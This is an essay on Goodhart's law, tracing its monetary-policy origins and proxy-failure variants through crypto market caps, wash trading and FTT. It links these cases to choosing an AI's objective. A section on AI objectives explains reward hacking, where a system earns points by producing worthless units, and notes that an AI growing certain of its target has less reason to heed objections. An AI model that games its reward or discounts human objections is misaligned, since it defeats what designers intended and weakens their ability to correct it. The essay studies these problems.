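# How metrics are inflated without gain, and what this means for choosing an AI's objective

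## What it means for a metric to be gamed

A metric is a quantity that someone measures to judge or steer something else. Schools use exam results to judge teaching, central banks have used the amount of money in circulation to steer inflation, and AI developers use numerical scores to shape what their systems do. People game a metric when they raise it in ways that do not improve what it was supposed to stand for.

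Some metrics are easy to game because they count things that somebody can produce for almost nothing, so the number can go up without anyone getting anything of value. For example, a cryptocurrency's market capitalisation is the latest price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens, and an issuer can create tokens at will. The objective that a designer gives an AI system may have the same weakness.

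### A factory paid by the nail

Suppose a factory owner wants nails that builders can use, and pays the manager a fixed sum per nail. A kilogram of steel makes 100 ordinary nails of ten grams each, or 10,000 pins of a tenth of a gram each, which can't hold anything together. The manager switches to pins, so the count rises a hundredfold, but the builders get no usable nails.

The owner's *true goal* is usable nails. A true goal is whatever the person who sets the metric wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The nail count is the *proxy*, or metric, which is the measurable quantity that the owner scores in place of the goal. A pin is a *cheap unit* because it counts as a full nail but costs far less to make than the nail the owner had in mind. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard someone tries to raise the score. A manager with a small bonus might shave a gram off each nail, while one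 with a large bonus and engineers trying thousands of designs will find the pin.

The count was a perfectly good proxy before the bonus. Every nail weighed about ten grams and nobody had a reason to change that.

People tell versions of this story as Soviet history. *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, describes a factory that made tiny shoes. The version about nails is probably a joke. A contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange linked it to a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, in which the manager of a factory scored by weight shows off a single gigantic nail.

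### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection reposted on a blog, he says he made the original remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. He told the audience that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". He meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation rather than on a theory.

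The regularity he had in mind linked the stock of money to incomes, and so to inflation. Economists at the Bank had fitted equations to it. One of them, L. D. Price, judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche soon had to re-examine that judgment in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. In 1971 the authorities had scrapped the ceilings on bank lending and the cartel through which the big banks fixed their interest rates. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, writes that by 1972 the equations were "spectacularly wrong". The Sydney conference paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984) in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

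One problem was that companies could profit by inflating M3, the broad measure of money that officials watched. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains that the cartel had kept the gap between lending and deposit rates constant throughout the period the equations covered, so the equations left it out. Once the banks competed, the gap narrowed, and at times in 1972 and 1973 it turned negative. A company could then make a profit by borrowing money and putting it straight back on deposit. At invented rates of 9% on the loan and 10% on the deposit, a company that borrowed £1 million would earn £10,000 a year and add £1 million to M3 without buying or building anything. People at the time called this the merry-go-round. The Bank's calls for "special deposits", which officials meant to leave the banks short of funds, made it worse by narrowing the gap further.

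It is uncertain how much of the growth in money was artificial. M3 grew at an annualised rate of almost 30% over six months of 1973, far above forecast, and an official study attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error to the merry-go-round. Goodhart still thinks that much of the increase was artificial and mattered little to the real economy, though he grants that there was also an unsustainable boom and that monetary factors aided it. In 1971 he had recommended M1, a narrower measure, because he expected M3 to mislead, and M1 stayed close to what earlier work predicted.

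So M3 was itself a count of money, and companies could add to it almost for free. It was not yet a formal target. The Chancellor, Denis Healey, announced an M3 target in July 1976, according to *The 1981 Budget*, a year after the Sydney conference. The companies wanted the interest and did not care about M3, so units that are easy to add can inflate a metric even when nobody is trying to raise it.

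McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, cites an encyclopaedia's explanation for the law, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets. The same explanation applies to the pins, because whoever supplies the things being counted can usually invent a new kind.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with noticing the problem first, and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor (quoted in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's. On Campbell's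 account, a school that games its exam results may end up with worse teaching as well as a less informative score.

The most quoted wording came later than either. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, wrote about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger, since he claimed only a tendency. Many measures remain useful after they become targets. To see which ones fail, and how, we need to distinguish several mechanisms that the slogan combines.

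### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In their model, a regulator, meaning whoever acts on the metric, chooses among possible states of the world. Each state *s* has a true value *G(s)*, which the regulator cannot see, and a visible score *M(s)*. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold *c* and accepts only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* is one way to apply more optimisation pressure.

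In the regressional variant, the score *M* is the true value *G* plus random noise. Suppose a firm hires whoever does best on an aptitude test, and that ability and luck each account for half of the variation in scores, both following a bell curve. An applicant who scores 20 points above average is expected to be only 10 points above average in ability. The firm still gets a good employee, but not as good as one would guess from the score, because it picked partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

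The extremal variant concerns scores outside the range where anyone has checked the proxy. A formula fitted to ordinary cases may omit terms that only become large outside that range. The relationship between the goal *G* and the proxy *M* may also change at some point *a*, so that *G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at or below *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is above it. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance. The link between measured speed and storm damage holds in ordinary weather but fails in the strongest storms, which matter most.

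Causal failures arise because the regulator does something to the system instead of merely selecting from it. There are three pictures:

- Goal ← *X* → Metric. A shared cause drives both. If two tests both reward general exam technique, a teacher who drills every student in technique removes one of the reasons why the two sets of scores moved together, and each test becomes a worse guide to the other.
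- Goal → *X* → Metric. The goal affects the metric through an intermediary. An infection raises body temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that lowers the temperature improves the reading and may leave the infection where it was.
- The regulator sets the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades in the register. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

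The adversarial variant needs a second party with its own goal. Sometimes the regulator gives that party no incentive. Suppose a funding body scores grant applications on merit plus polish, and a consultant who favours one field of research polishes only that field's applications. The funder then picks the consultant's field without meaning to. In the paper's notation, the funder's metric is *M* = *G* + *X*, where *G* is merit and *X* is polish, and the consultant makes *X* correlate with the consultant's own goal.

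In other cases the regulator creates the incentive by rewarding the agent according to the metric *M*. The agent's goal becomes its old goal plus *M*, so it looks for a factor *Y* that affects *M* and that the regulator either had not observed or had assumed was constant. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a story about bounties on snakes.

The pins are an example of the cobra effect. *Y* is the weight of a nail, which was constant until the owner started paying by the piece. If the owner had inflated the count personally, say to impress a bank, the same act would be metric manipulation, and the paper treats the ordinary cobra effect as metric manipulation carried out by an agent. The merry-go-round fits less well. The gap between interest rates had also always been constant before it changed, but the authorities' own reform changed it and nobody was paying companies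 to raise M3, so the case is closer to a causal failure than to a cobra effect. The variants often occur together, and a factory making ten thousand pins from a kilogram of steel has also gone well outside the range in which the count was informative.

The factory owner's problem differs from that of the firm with the aptitude test. The firm had a noisy score, and a more accurate test would reduce the noise. The pin count has no noise to remove, and the owner would still have no nails even if an inspector counted the pins perfectly. With a noisy metric, the regulator chooses badly among things that already exist, whereas in the factory somebody produces new things because the metric counts them. Because of this difference, remedies for one problem can be useless against the other.

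### The cobra bounty

In the usual telling, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, local people bred cobras to collect the money, and when the officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their stock, leaving more snakes than before. The economist Horst Siebert named the cobra effect after this story in 2001. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly call the story "supposed".

Cobra bounties did exist. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) describes a trial at Bangalore in 1873, in which Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas per cobra and villagers brought in bags of up to 20. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, they brought far fewer. Nicholson predicted that at a high enough price people would look for cobras "in distant places" and keep them "alive until required for the market", but he reported no case of this.

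There seems to be no evidence that anyone actually bred snakes for the reward. For *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, searched newspapers and government files from the period and found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. It did find a rumour that gained authority over time. In September 1873 a newspaper reported an allegation of breeding and doubted it in the same sentence. By 1877 the Bombay government was arguing that higher rewards would simply put "a premium on breeding them", but it cited no instance. Ten years later the government asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". The rescue group wants people to stop using the term, so it has a stake in the answer, and its search cannot rule out small-scale breeding. Still,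 the story should count as an illustration, not as evidence that bounties backfire.

Nicholson's scheme could be gamed without any breeding, because a cobra brought in from a distant district would earn the full reward without making Bangalore safer. According to the records, the secretary traced the rumour to villagers who collected wild snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in order to claim the reward for the young. He thought officials should encourage this. The villagers were presumably removing snakes that would have hatched anyway, so the practice had a real benefit even though it looked like gaming.

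### When the score rises, what happens to the goal?

In the factory example, the manager first responds to the bonus by repairing some idle machines, which raises both the count and the supply of usable nails. The manager then adds a night shift that makes pins out of scrap. This raises the count, but builders get as many nails as before. When steel runs short, the pins start using metal that would have become nails, so builders get fewer.

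A score can therefore rise while the goal improves, stops improving, or gets worse. Theorists have formally defined the last two cases as weak and strong Goodhart effects. Whether easily made units harm the goal depends largely on whether they use up something it also needs. Making them from scrap on a night shift takes nothing from the builders, but making them from scarce steel uses up material the builders badly need.

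Knowing which variant is at work is also not enough to predict the outcome. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives two cases that involve only noise. In the first, which it credits to Garrabrant, the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly follow a bell curve, so picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a lot of the goal.

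The second case has ten possible actions. Five are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value are typically off by about $2. The other five each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by about $100. Every estimate is right on average and nobody cheats, but someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because the less accurate estimates produce the largest overestimates.

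### Why an AI's objective is a proxy

To train an AI system by optimisation, its designers need an objective that a computer can evaluate. They want something like truthful answers, or working software that people are glad to have. Nobody has a formula for that, so they write a stand-in or train one from examples of what people prefer. *Value specification* is the task of stating what counts as good in a form that an agent can optimise. Any imperfect specification is a proxy in the same sense as the nail count.

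Arbital uses *V* for the values people actually hold and *U* for the function the AI ends up maximising. A search for high *U* tends to favour options where *U* is mistakenly higher than *V*. This can happen without malice or any knowledge of *V*, just as the factory manager can end up making pins without disliking builders. A more capable system in effect searches a larger space of options, so it is more likely to find errors, including small ones that a weaker system would never have reached.

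Designers could respond by having the AI treat *U* as an uncertain estimate of *V* and improve it by learning. They would then have to define what *U* estimates, and Arbital calls that definition *T*. More learning brings *U* closer to *T* but doesn't close any gap between *T* and *V*. As the AI grows more certain about *T*, it also has less reason to hesitate when people object.

*Reward hacking* occurs when an AI system obtains a high reward by means that its designers did not intend and do not value. If the reward counts units of some kind, the system may happen to produce a worthless version that is easy to produce during training. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, so the system can learn to produce more of these units without understanding that they are worthless.

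## How market capitalisation counts tokens that could not be sold at the quoted price

An issuer of cryptocurrency can create a million tokens with a few lines of code, without even the little steel that the nail factory needed for each pin. Market capitalisation counts each token at the latest price, and simple arithmetic shows exactly how far the total can exceed what the tokens would sell for.

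### MollyCoin

White (2022), in *Cryptocurrency "market caps" and notional value*, imagines writing code that creates a million tokens called MollyCoin. They are worth about $0, because nobody has put any money in and the tokens don't represent any good or service. White then persuades one person to buy one token for $1. At that price, the million tokens have a market cap of $1 million, but only one dollar has changed hands, and White probably has little chance of finding someone to buy the other 999,999.

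Market cap is the price multiplied by the number of circulating tokens, and the issuer influences both. The issuer arranged the sale that set the price, and market-cap trackers such as CoinMarketCap generally get the number of circulating tokens from the team behind the token. These trackers count tokens that could be traded, even if no one has ever traded them. If CoinMarketCap lists MollyCoin, the reported value of all cryptocurrencies also rises by $1 million.

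Most token trades don't involve dollars, so White gives a second version. Suppose there are as many MollyCoins as units of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and someone pays one Ether for one MollyCoin. MollyCoin now has the same market cap as Ether, which was about $165 billion in July 2022. Even if $165 billion of real money backed Ether, the two tokens would have a combined market cap of $330 billion, because each dollar backing Ether is counted twice. Holders could never take out that much. If the next issuer prices a token in MollyCoin, the same dollars are counted a third time.

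### What the tokens would fetch

*Why market cap is dumb* (2022) describes a shoebox of marbles that its writer found for sale as a child, with a sign that read 25 cents per marble. The boy selling them let the whole box go for $5. If it held 300 marbles, the box would have cost $75 at the sign's price. The 25 cents was a *marginal price*, the price at which one more unit changes hands, and it didn't hold for all the marbles together.

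On some cryptocurrency exchanges, we can calculate how much an entire holding would sell for. A constant-product exchange is a program that holds a pool of two assets and trades with anyone. If it holds *x* of one asset and *y* of the other, each trade must leave the product *x* × *y* unchanged (ignoring fees). Maymin (2026) explains in *Option Pricing on Automated Market Maker Tokens* that the marginal price of the second asset is then *x*/*y*, and that the terms get worse as a trade gets larger. In one of Maymin's examples, a trader adds 10% to the pool's reserve of the first asset, which raises the price of the second by 21%.

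In an invented example, a pool holds $1,000 and 1,000 tokens, so the product of the two amounts is 1,000,000 and the price is $1. There are 1,000,000 tokens in total, so the market cap is $1 million. The 999,000 tokens outside the pool are worth $999,000 at the quoted price. The table shows what happens as their owners sell them into the pool.

| Tokens sold so far | Dollars raised so far | Price afterwards | Market cap afterwards |
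|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1 | $1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | $500 | $0.25 | $250,000 |
| 9,000 | $900 | $0.01 | $10,000 |
| 999,000 | $999 | $0.000001 | $1 |

In the last row, the pool ends with 1,000,000 tokens, so it must hold $1 to keep the product the same, and it has paid out the other $999. It could never pay out more than the $1,000 it started with. Selling 0.1% of the supply cut the market cap by three quarters.

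Suppose that, before any of these sales, the issuer creates another million tokens and keeps them. Nobody has traded with the pool, so the price is still $1 and the market cap doubles to $2 million. If the owners then sold all 1,999,000 tokens outside the pool, they would raise $999.50, which is 50 cents more than they could have raised without the new tokens.

Some real tokens also enter circulation without passing through a pool. Maymin describes Bittensor, a network of AI services in which each service has its own token. For each service, the network issues roughly one token every 12 seconds to the people who run and support it. These tokens add to the supply immediately but lower the price only if the recipients sell.

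Buying has a similarly outsized effect. Someone who puts $1,000 into the original pool gets 500 tokens and leaves the price at $4, so the market cap rises by $3 million. The effect also occurs with shares, though it is far smaller. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2020) estimates that investing $1 in the US stock market raises its total value by about $5, and *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $8 across specifications. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) puts the figure for a single company at about $1, compared with only about one cent in standard models. So we can't infer from a rise in market cap how much money people have put in, even for large companies.

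### Why buyers who foresee sales pay less

Somebody who buys a token to resell it cares about the price on the day of resale. If the owners of the 999,000 tokens outside the pool are going to sell them all tomorrow, each token will be worth a ten-thousandth of a cent after the sale, so nobody who knows this will pay $1 today. Anyone else who holds tokens will want to sell first, so the price will fall before the large sale begins.

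There is some evidence that buyers anticipate sales by insiders. *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?* (Dong, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes price changes around "unlocks", the dates on which insiders become free to sell their tokens. In January 2023 the foundation behind the dYdX token announced that it was postponing an unlock from February to December, and the price rose. That November, dYdX and two other tokens fell ahead of large scheduled unlocks. The paper also cites a study of 1,948 agreements that stopped insiders from selling shares after a company went public. Over the three days around the expiry of these agreements, share prices fell about 1.5% relative to what was expected.

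This evidence is suggestive at best. The token episodes are few, and Dong and colleagues use them to motivate a different explanation, that insiders who can sell have less reason to keep the market running. The expiry dates of the share agreements were also public, so if buyers had fully allowed for the sales in advance, the shares should have fallen little when the agreements expired.

Buyers may react to claims that nobody has seen. In June 2026 the developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' transactions, repaired a flaw and later said that they couldn't rule out past abuse. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing the Unprovable*, found that in the 24 hours after that statement Zcash did about 16% worse than its usual link with Bitcoin would predict. The researchers don't attribute the drop to the statement, and Zcash's price had been falling before it.

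The price does not always reflect what buyers foresee, though. If the issuer owns every token outside the pool, sceptics have none to sell and can only decline to buy. Without trades, the pool keeps quoting $1, and the market cap stays at $1 million.

### Marginal price against total value

Let *U*(*q*) be the total value of *q* units to the people who have them. The derivative *U′*(*q*) is the value that one more unit adds, and in a working market it is roughly the price. A market cap with an up-to-date price is therefore roughly *U′*(*q*) × *q*. How close this comes to *U*(*q*) depends on how quickly the value of an extra unit falls as *q* grows.

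| Total value *U*(*q*) | Up-to-date metric *U′*(*q*) × *q* | Value and metric at 100 units | Value and metric at 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | *q* | 100 and 100 | 10,000 and 10,000 |
| √*q* | √*q* / 2 | 10 and 5 | 100 and 50 |
| log *q* | 1 | 4.6 and 1 | 9.2 and 1 |

If every unit is worth as much as the last, the metric equals the true value. If total value grows as the square root of the number of units, the metric is always half the true value but still ranks the options correctly. If total value grows as the natural logarithm, the metric stays at 1 however many units exist, so it misses real gains.

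The up-to-date metric therefore never overstates the value at the quantities in the table. MollyCoin's market cap is far too high because White measured the price when one token had been sold and multiplied it by a million. If value is the natural logarithm of quantity, the price at one unit is 1, so the metric calculated from that price is 1,000,000 for a million units, while their value is about 13.8.

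Measuring the price again as quantity grows keeps the metric from overstating the value of new units. Each extra unit adds the same amount to the score forever if the price is fixed, but adds about *U′*(*q*) + *q* × *U″*(*q*) if the price is kept up to date, where *U′* is the marginal value and *U″* is the rate at which it changes. When extra units are worth less and less, *U″* is negative, so a new unit raises the metric by no more than the value it adds. An agent scored on a fixed price should therefore produce without limit if production is cheap, while an agent scored on an up-to-date price gains nothing from units that have become worthless.

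A price should count as "up to date" only if it reflects all the units being counted. In the pool example, the price would still be $1 after the issuer created the second million tokens, even if someone checked it every second. The price can reflect those tokens only once somebody offers them for sale or buyers expect that to happen.

A cryptocurrency's market cap may stay flat however many tokens exist. *Valuation, Liquidity Price, and Stability of Cryptocurrencies* (Caginalp and Caginalp, 2018) argues that an asset with no value by traditional measures tends to trade near the number of dollars available for it divided by the number of units. If traders have set aside $1 million and there are a million tokens, the price drifts towards $1. With two million tokens, it drifts towards 50 cents, and the market cap is still $1 million. *Cryptocurrency Equilibria Through Game Theoretic Optimization*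 (2018) cites laboratory markets in which this ratio of cash to shares was a primary factor in the size of bubbles.

Scoring by an up-to-date price can also reward scarcity. In the pool example, the number of tokens sold multiplied by the price after the sale is $250 for 1,000 tokens, $90 for 9,000 and about $1 for 999,000, even though the total raised keeps going up. An agent scored this way would do best to stop at 1,000, or to destroy some tokens if it already had more. Mongardini and Mei (2025), in *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, found issuers of joke cryptocurrencies who regularly destroy tokens to inflate the price.

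### Does market capitalisation mean anything?

*Market Capitalization is Semantically Invalid* (2025), a blog essay by The Wayward Axolotl, argues that multiplying a share's price *P* by the number of shares *N* doesn't give the total of anything. If you weigh one brick from a pile of identical bricks and multiply by the number of bricks, you get the mass of the pile, because each brick has that mass. You could check the answer by weighing the whole pile. A share doesn't have a price in the way a brick has a mass, since the price is a fact about the last transaction. According to the essay, there are therefore no *N* things of size *P* to add up. The essay accepts that selling a lot of shares would lower the price, but says this isn't why the number is meaningless.

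A marginal price does carry information. In a busy market, it is the price at which current owners would rather keep their shares and everyone else would rather not buy more. That makes it a good guide to the value of the next share, but not of all the shares together. It is a much weaker guide for MollyCoin, where there has been only one sale.

I think the best reply to the brick argument, as applied to shares, is that shares are anchored to future dividends.

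Each share carries an equal claim on whatever the company pays out, so the claims can be added together. Someone who owned every share would receive all the profits without having to sell anything. This is also why a company can't raise its value by printing shares. If its future profits are worth $1 million today and it has a million shares, each is worth $1. If it gives away another million shares, each is worth 50 cents and the total is still $1 million. The Bitcoin Pulse (2021), a personal blog, accepts market cap for shares but calls it "a clever fiction" for coins.

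Economists disagree about how good the approximation is for shares. Jeffrey Rogers Hummel, quoted in Econlib's *Does valuing all of a firm's stock at the market price*, thinks it is good. He argues that nearly all investors hold shares for their future returns, so a small change in price should bring in many buyers or sellers. That would make *U* close to a straight line. A reader objected that buyers of whole companies pay about 40% more than the market price on average. David Henderson, who posted Hummel's argument, had already told another reader that a takeover brings new information, probably because the market expects the new owner to run the company better. The reader who objected replied that shareholders sometimes reject a bid of, say, $13 and the price stays at $10, which is hard to explain if the bid revealed a higher value.

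The takeover premium suggests that market cap is too low, whereas MollyCoin's market cap is plainly too high. Both can be true because the first concerns units that people own and the second concerns units that nobody has agreed to buy. People who own a share have chosen to keep it at the current price, so it is worth at least that much to them. Units without a buyer will sell only at lower prices. Outside investors hold most of the shares in a typical large company, but only one MollyCoin has ever found a buyer.

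*A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* (Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer, 2012) suggests replacing the quoted value of a holding with the amount its sale would be expected to raise. If the price has dropped by a fraction *I* when the last share is sold, the seller gets the quoted value multiplied by 1 − ⅔*I*, so a 15% drop costs the seller 10% of the quoted value. Caccioli and colleagues say the gap isn't serious for heavily traded shares. Their formula covers only orderly sales that are small compared with daily trading, so it can't be used to estimate how much the sale of a whole company would raise.

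*Crypto I* (Trencseni, 2022) discusses FTT, a token whose market cap briefly reached $28 billion. Trencseni argues that newly created tokens are worth nothing because, when a customer pays an exchange $1,000 for them, the customer and the exchange still have $1,000 between them. The accounting is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Buying a painting doesn't create any dollars either, and the painting may still be worth something to its owner.

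### Where the comparison with an AI's objective holds

Suppose developers are training a research assistant. Readers like an answer better when it cites a source, so the developers give the system one point per source. The first source is worth about a point to the reader, the fifth is worth much less, and the fiftieth just makes the answer longer. An answer with fifty sources still scores fifty points, because the scoring multiplies the value of the first source by fifty. MollyCoin's market cap was calculated the same way, and an objective that values every paperclip at one cent has the same flaw.

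Pricing a token in Ether is similar to training one AI system on scores produced by another, as developers sometimes do. If those scores are a poor guide to what people want, a high score adds no new evidence about what they want, just as a price in Ether adds no new dollars.

The AI case differs from the token case in several ways, most of which make it worse. Token buyers lose their own money if they overpay, so they have a reason to find out how many tokens exist and who is about to sell. A fixed reward function has no buyers to make such checks, so it keeps giving one point per source until the developers notice the problem and change it.

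An issuer also has to sell tokens to profit from them directly, and the sale shows what they are worth. Training involves no such sale, so an AI gets points for the fifty sources even if nobody reads them.

Surplus MollyCoins and the factory's pins also lack value for different reasons. All MollyCoins are identical, but there are too many of them for the people who want one. The factory's pins were useless from the first one made. Measuring the price again would deal with the surplus MollyCoins, but the factory owner would have to look at what the manager was now making, because a new valuation of ordinary nails would not show what pins were worth.

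The brick argument doesn't carry over either. All the shares in a company together may have no value beyond what somebody would pay for them. But whether builders have usable nails, or a reader has a better answer, doesn't depend on what anyone would pay. So the designer of an AI system usually has a true goal that the metric can fail to capture, even when nobody can measure that goal.

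## What happened when markets and employees were scored

MollyCoin is made up, but people have inflated real metrics in similar ways. Journalists or regulators exposed most of the cases here, and metrics that work well rarely make the news. The cases can therefore show how people inflate a metric, but not how often.

### Exchanges that traded with themselves

A cryptocurrency exchange is a business that lets customers trade coins, usually for a fee. Customers often pick an exchange with a high trading volume (the total value of its trades) because it is easier to find someone to trade with there. *Wash trading* means buying and selling with oneself or an accomplice to create a false price or trading volume. An exchange that trades with itself pays any fee to itself, so it can add dollars of reported volume with little more than a simple program.

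Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto wash trading*, examined 448 million trades in four major coins on 29 exchanges between July and November 2019. Three of the exchanges held a licence from New York State, which makes them submit records of every trade. The researchers couldn't see who was behind each trade, so they checked whether the trade sizes looked like those that real traders choose. They used three tests:

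- **First digits.** Under Benford's law, amounts that grow and shrink by percentages start with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). About 30% should start with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9.
- **Round sizes.** People prefer to trade round amounts. On Bitstamp, a licensed exchange, trades of exactly 0.02 bitcoin made up 16% of all trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoin, while the most common unrounded size made up 2.5%.
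- **Large trades.** In established markets, the share of trades bigger than *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^(−*α*), with *α* between 1 and 2. The researchers checked whether the largest trades on each exchange followed the same pattern.

The licensed exchanges passed every test. The table divides the others by how much traffic their websites received.

| | Licensed (3 exchanges) | Unlicensed, more traffic (10) | Unlicensed, less traffic (16) |
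|---|---|---|---|
| First digits break Benford's law for at least one coin | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| No preference for round sizes for any coin | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Large trades outside the usual range for every coin | 0% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Estimated share of volume that was false | under 5% | 53.4% | 81.7% |

To estimate the false volume, Cong and colleagues assumed that honest trading has a similar mix of round and unrounded sizes on every exchange. Suppose licensed exchanges have $70 of unrounded trades for every $30 of round ones. If an unlicensed exchange reports $6 million of round trades and $94 million of unrounded ones, the round trades would normally come with only $14 million of unrounded ones, so the other $80 million counts as false. This example uses a simple ratio, but the researchers fitted the relationship with a regression. When they used two licensed exchanges to predict the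 third, they flagged less than 5% of its volume as false on average. For all the unlicensed exchanges together, they estimated that 77.5% of reported volume was false.

The assumption about the mix is the weak point. Legitimate trading programs also tend to use unrounded sizes, so if they are more common on unlicensed exchanges, the method will count some of their trades as false. Adjusting for an exchange's age, rank and number of visitors lowers the average estimate from over 70% to about 61%. The comparison also doesn't prove that licences keep exchanges honest, since honest exchanges may be more willing to apply for them.

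At least one exchange has admitted to wash trading. An earlier draft of *Crypto Wash Trading* (Cong, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a settlement in which Coinsquare, a Canadian exchange, admitted to about 840,000 such trades worth around 590,000 bitcoins.

Exchanges gained customers by inflating their volume. CoinMarketCap ranked them almost exactly by reported volume, and 17 of the unlicensed exchanges got more than 30% of their web traffic from its links. Coinbene, one of the less visited exchanges, reported about $51 billion of trading, more than three times as much as Coinbase, the largest licensed exchange. An exchange that faked 70% of its volume rose 46 places (according to the paper's introduction) or more than 25 (according to a later section). Higher reported volume predicted more genuine trading the following week. Exchanges less than five years old faked about 81% of their volume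 on average, compared with 48% for older ones, perhaps because they had fewer customers and less reputation to lose.

Some exchanges got their customers to inflate trading volume for them. Fcoin, for example, rewarded trades with its own tokens, which gave people a reason to trade back and forth.

Wash trading was also associated with higher prices, but only briefly. When false volume rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the coin's return was 0.63% higher that week and 0.42% lower the next. Anyone who bought because of the extra activity would have lost part of the gain.

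Industry reports had already accused exchanges of faking volume, and the exchanges had denied it. After Cong and colleagues circulated their findings, CoinMarketCap and another tracker, CoinGecko, stopped ranking exchanges by volume alone, so the estimates describe the market in 2019 and may not describe it now. The tests may also have become less reliable, because a wash trader who reads the paper can program false trades in round sizes.

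### One deposit counted several times

Cryptocurrency investors often judge a network by its "total value locked", the dollar value of everything deposited in its financial programs. They take it as a sign of how much money people trust the network with.

Suppose someone deposits $100 in one program and gets a receipt that can itself be traded. They deposit the receipt in a second program, which issues another receipt, and deposit that in a third. The total value locked, which counts deposited dollars, is now $300, although only $100 has come in. Counting the same $100 again only requires writing another program.

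Ian Macalinao, the chief architect of Saber, an exchange on the Solana network, did this deliberately. He built another program, Sunny, on top of Saber. CoinDesk (2022), a cryptocurrency news outlet, obtained a memo in which he described a scheme to stack programs "such that a dollar could be counted several times". He also used at least 11 pseudonyms to make the programs seem to come from independent developers. According to extracts from CoinDesk's investigation posted on Hubski, a discussion site, he calculated that Saber and Sunny accounted for $7.5 billion of Solana's $10.5 billion at their peak, billions of which were counted twice.

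The pseudonyms did not affect how many times each deposit was counted. The count would have been the same if 11 real developers had written the programs. But Macalinao needed investors to keep taking the total seriously, and other extracts on Hubski show that he thought the metric would look "more silly" if people knew that one team had built everything.

He and his brother gained a reputation as star developers, which helped them raise a $100 million venture capital fund. Macalinao also believed that the scheme had contributed to the rise in the price of SOL, Solana's currency, though it is hard to tell how much. Solana's total kept growing and reached $15 billion in November 2021. Saber's had dropped 64% by then, so other things must have been pushing Solana's total up too.

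Macalinao called total value locked a "vanity metric", but it bothered him that Ethereum's was so much higher than Solana's. He thought Ethereum developers were already stacking programs and counting deposits twice. Someone who thinks a metric is silly may still inflate it because a rival's score is inflated and investors compare the two.

The scheme came to light when CoinDesk published the memo in August 2022, several months after the peak.

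### FTT as collateral

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX issued a token called FTT. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2022), Alameda received FTT "at no cost" and then used it as collateral for loans.

CoinDesk's *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* described a private document that listed $14.6 billion of assets at Alameda. The Block's *Binance to sell FTX token holdings* reported that these included $3.66 billion of "unlocked FTT" and $2.16 billion of "FTT collateral", so FTT made up about 40% of the total.

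Alameda valued all its FTT at the trading price, as market capitalisation does. But Alameda and FTX owned most of the FTT in existence and only a small part was in circulation, so a large sale would have pushed the price down. It is unclear how much Alameda's tokens would have raised, but White gives the example of hackers who stole tokens with a quoted value of $166 million and could get only about $3 million for them, or 2%, because their own sales crashed the price.

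The SEC alleges that Alameda also bought large amounts of FTT to keep the price up. Each purchase could raise the quoted value of all the FTT it already held. Alameda used FTT as collateral, so at a higher quoted value it could borrow more from outside lenders, and it borrowed billions of dollars. The lenders bore the risk that the tokens would not sell for their quoted value.

Bankman-Fried seems to have understood the problem. On October 12, 2022, while discussing price manipulation on another platform, he publicly distinguished a token's "current price" from its "fair price". He warned that large holdings of hard-to-sell tokens can have a big effect on the market, and said FTX had stricter collateral rules for such holdings. FTX also automatically sold a customer's assets when their collateral fell too low, but, according to the complaint, he had told engineers to exempt Alameda from this.

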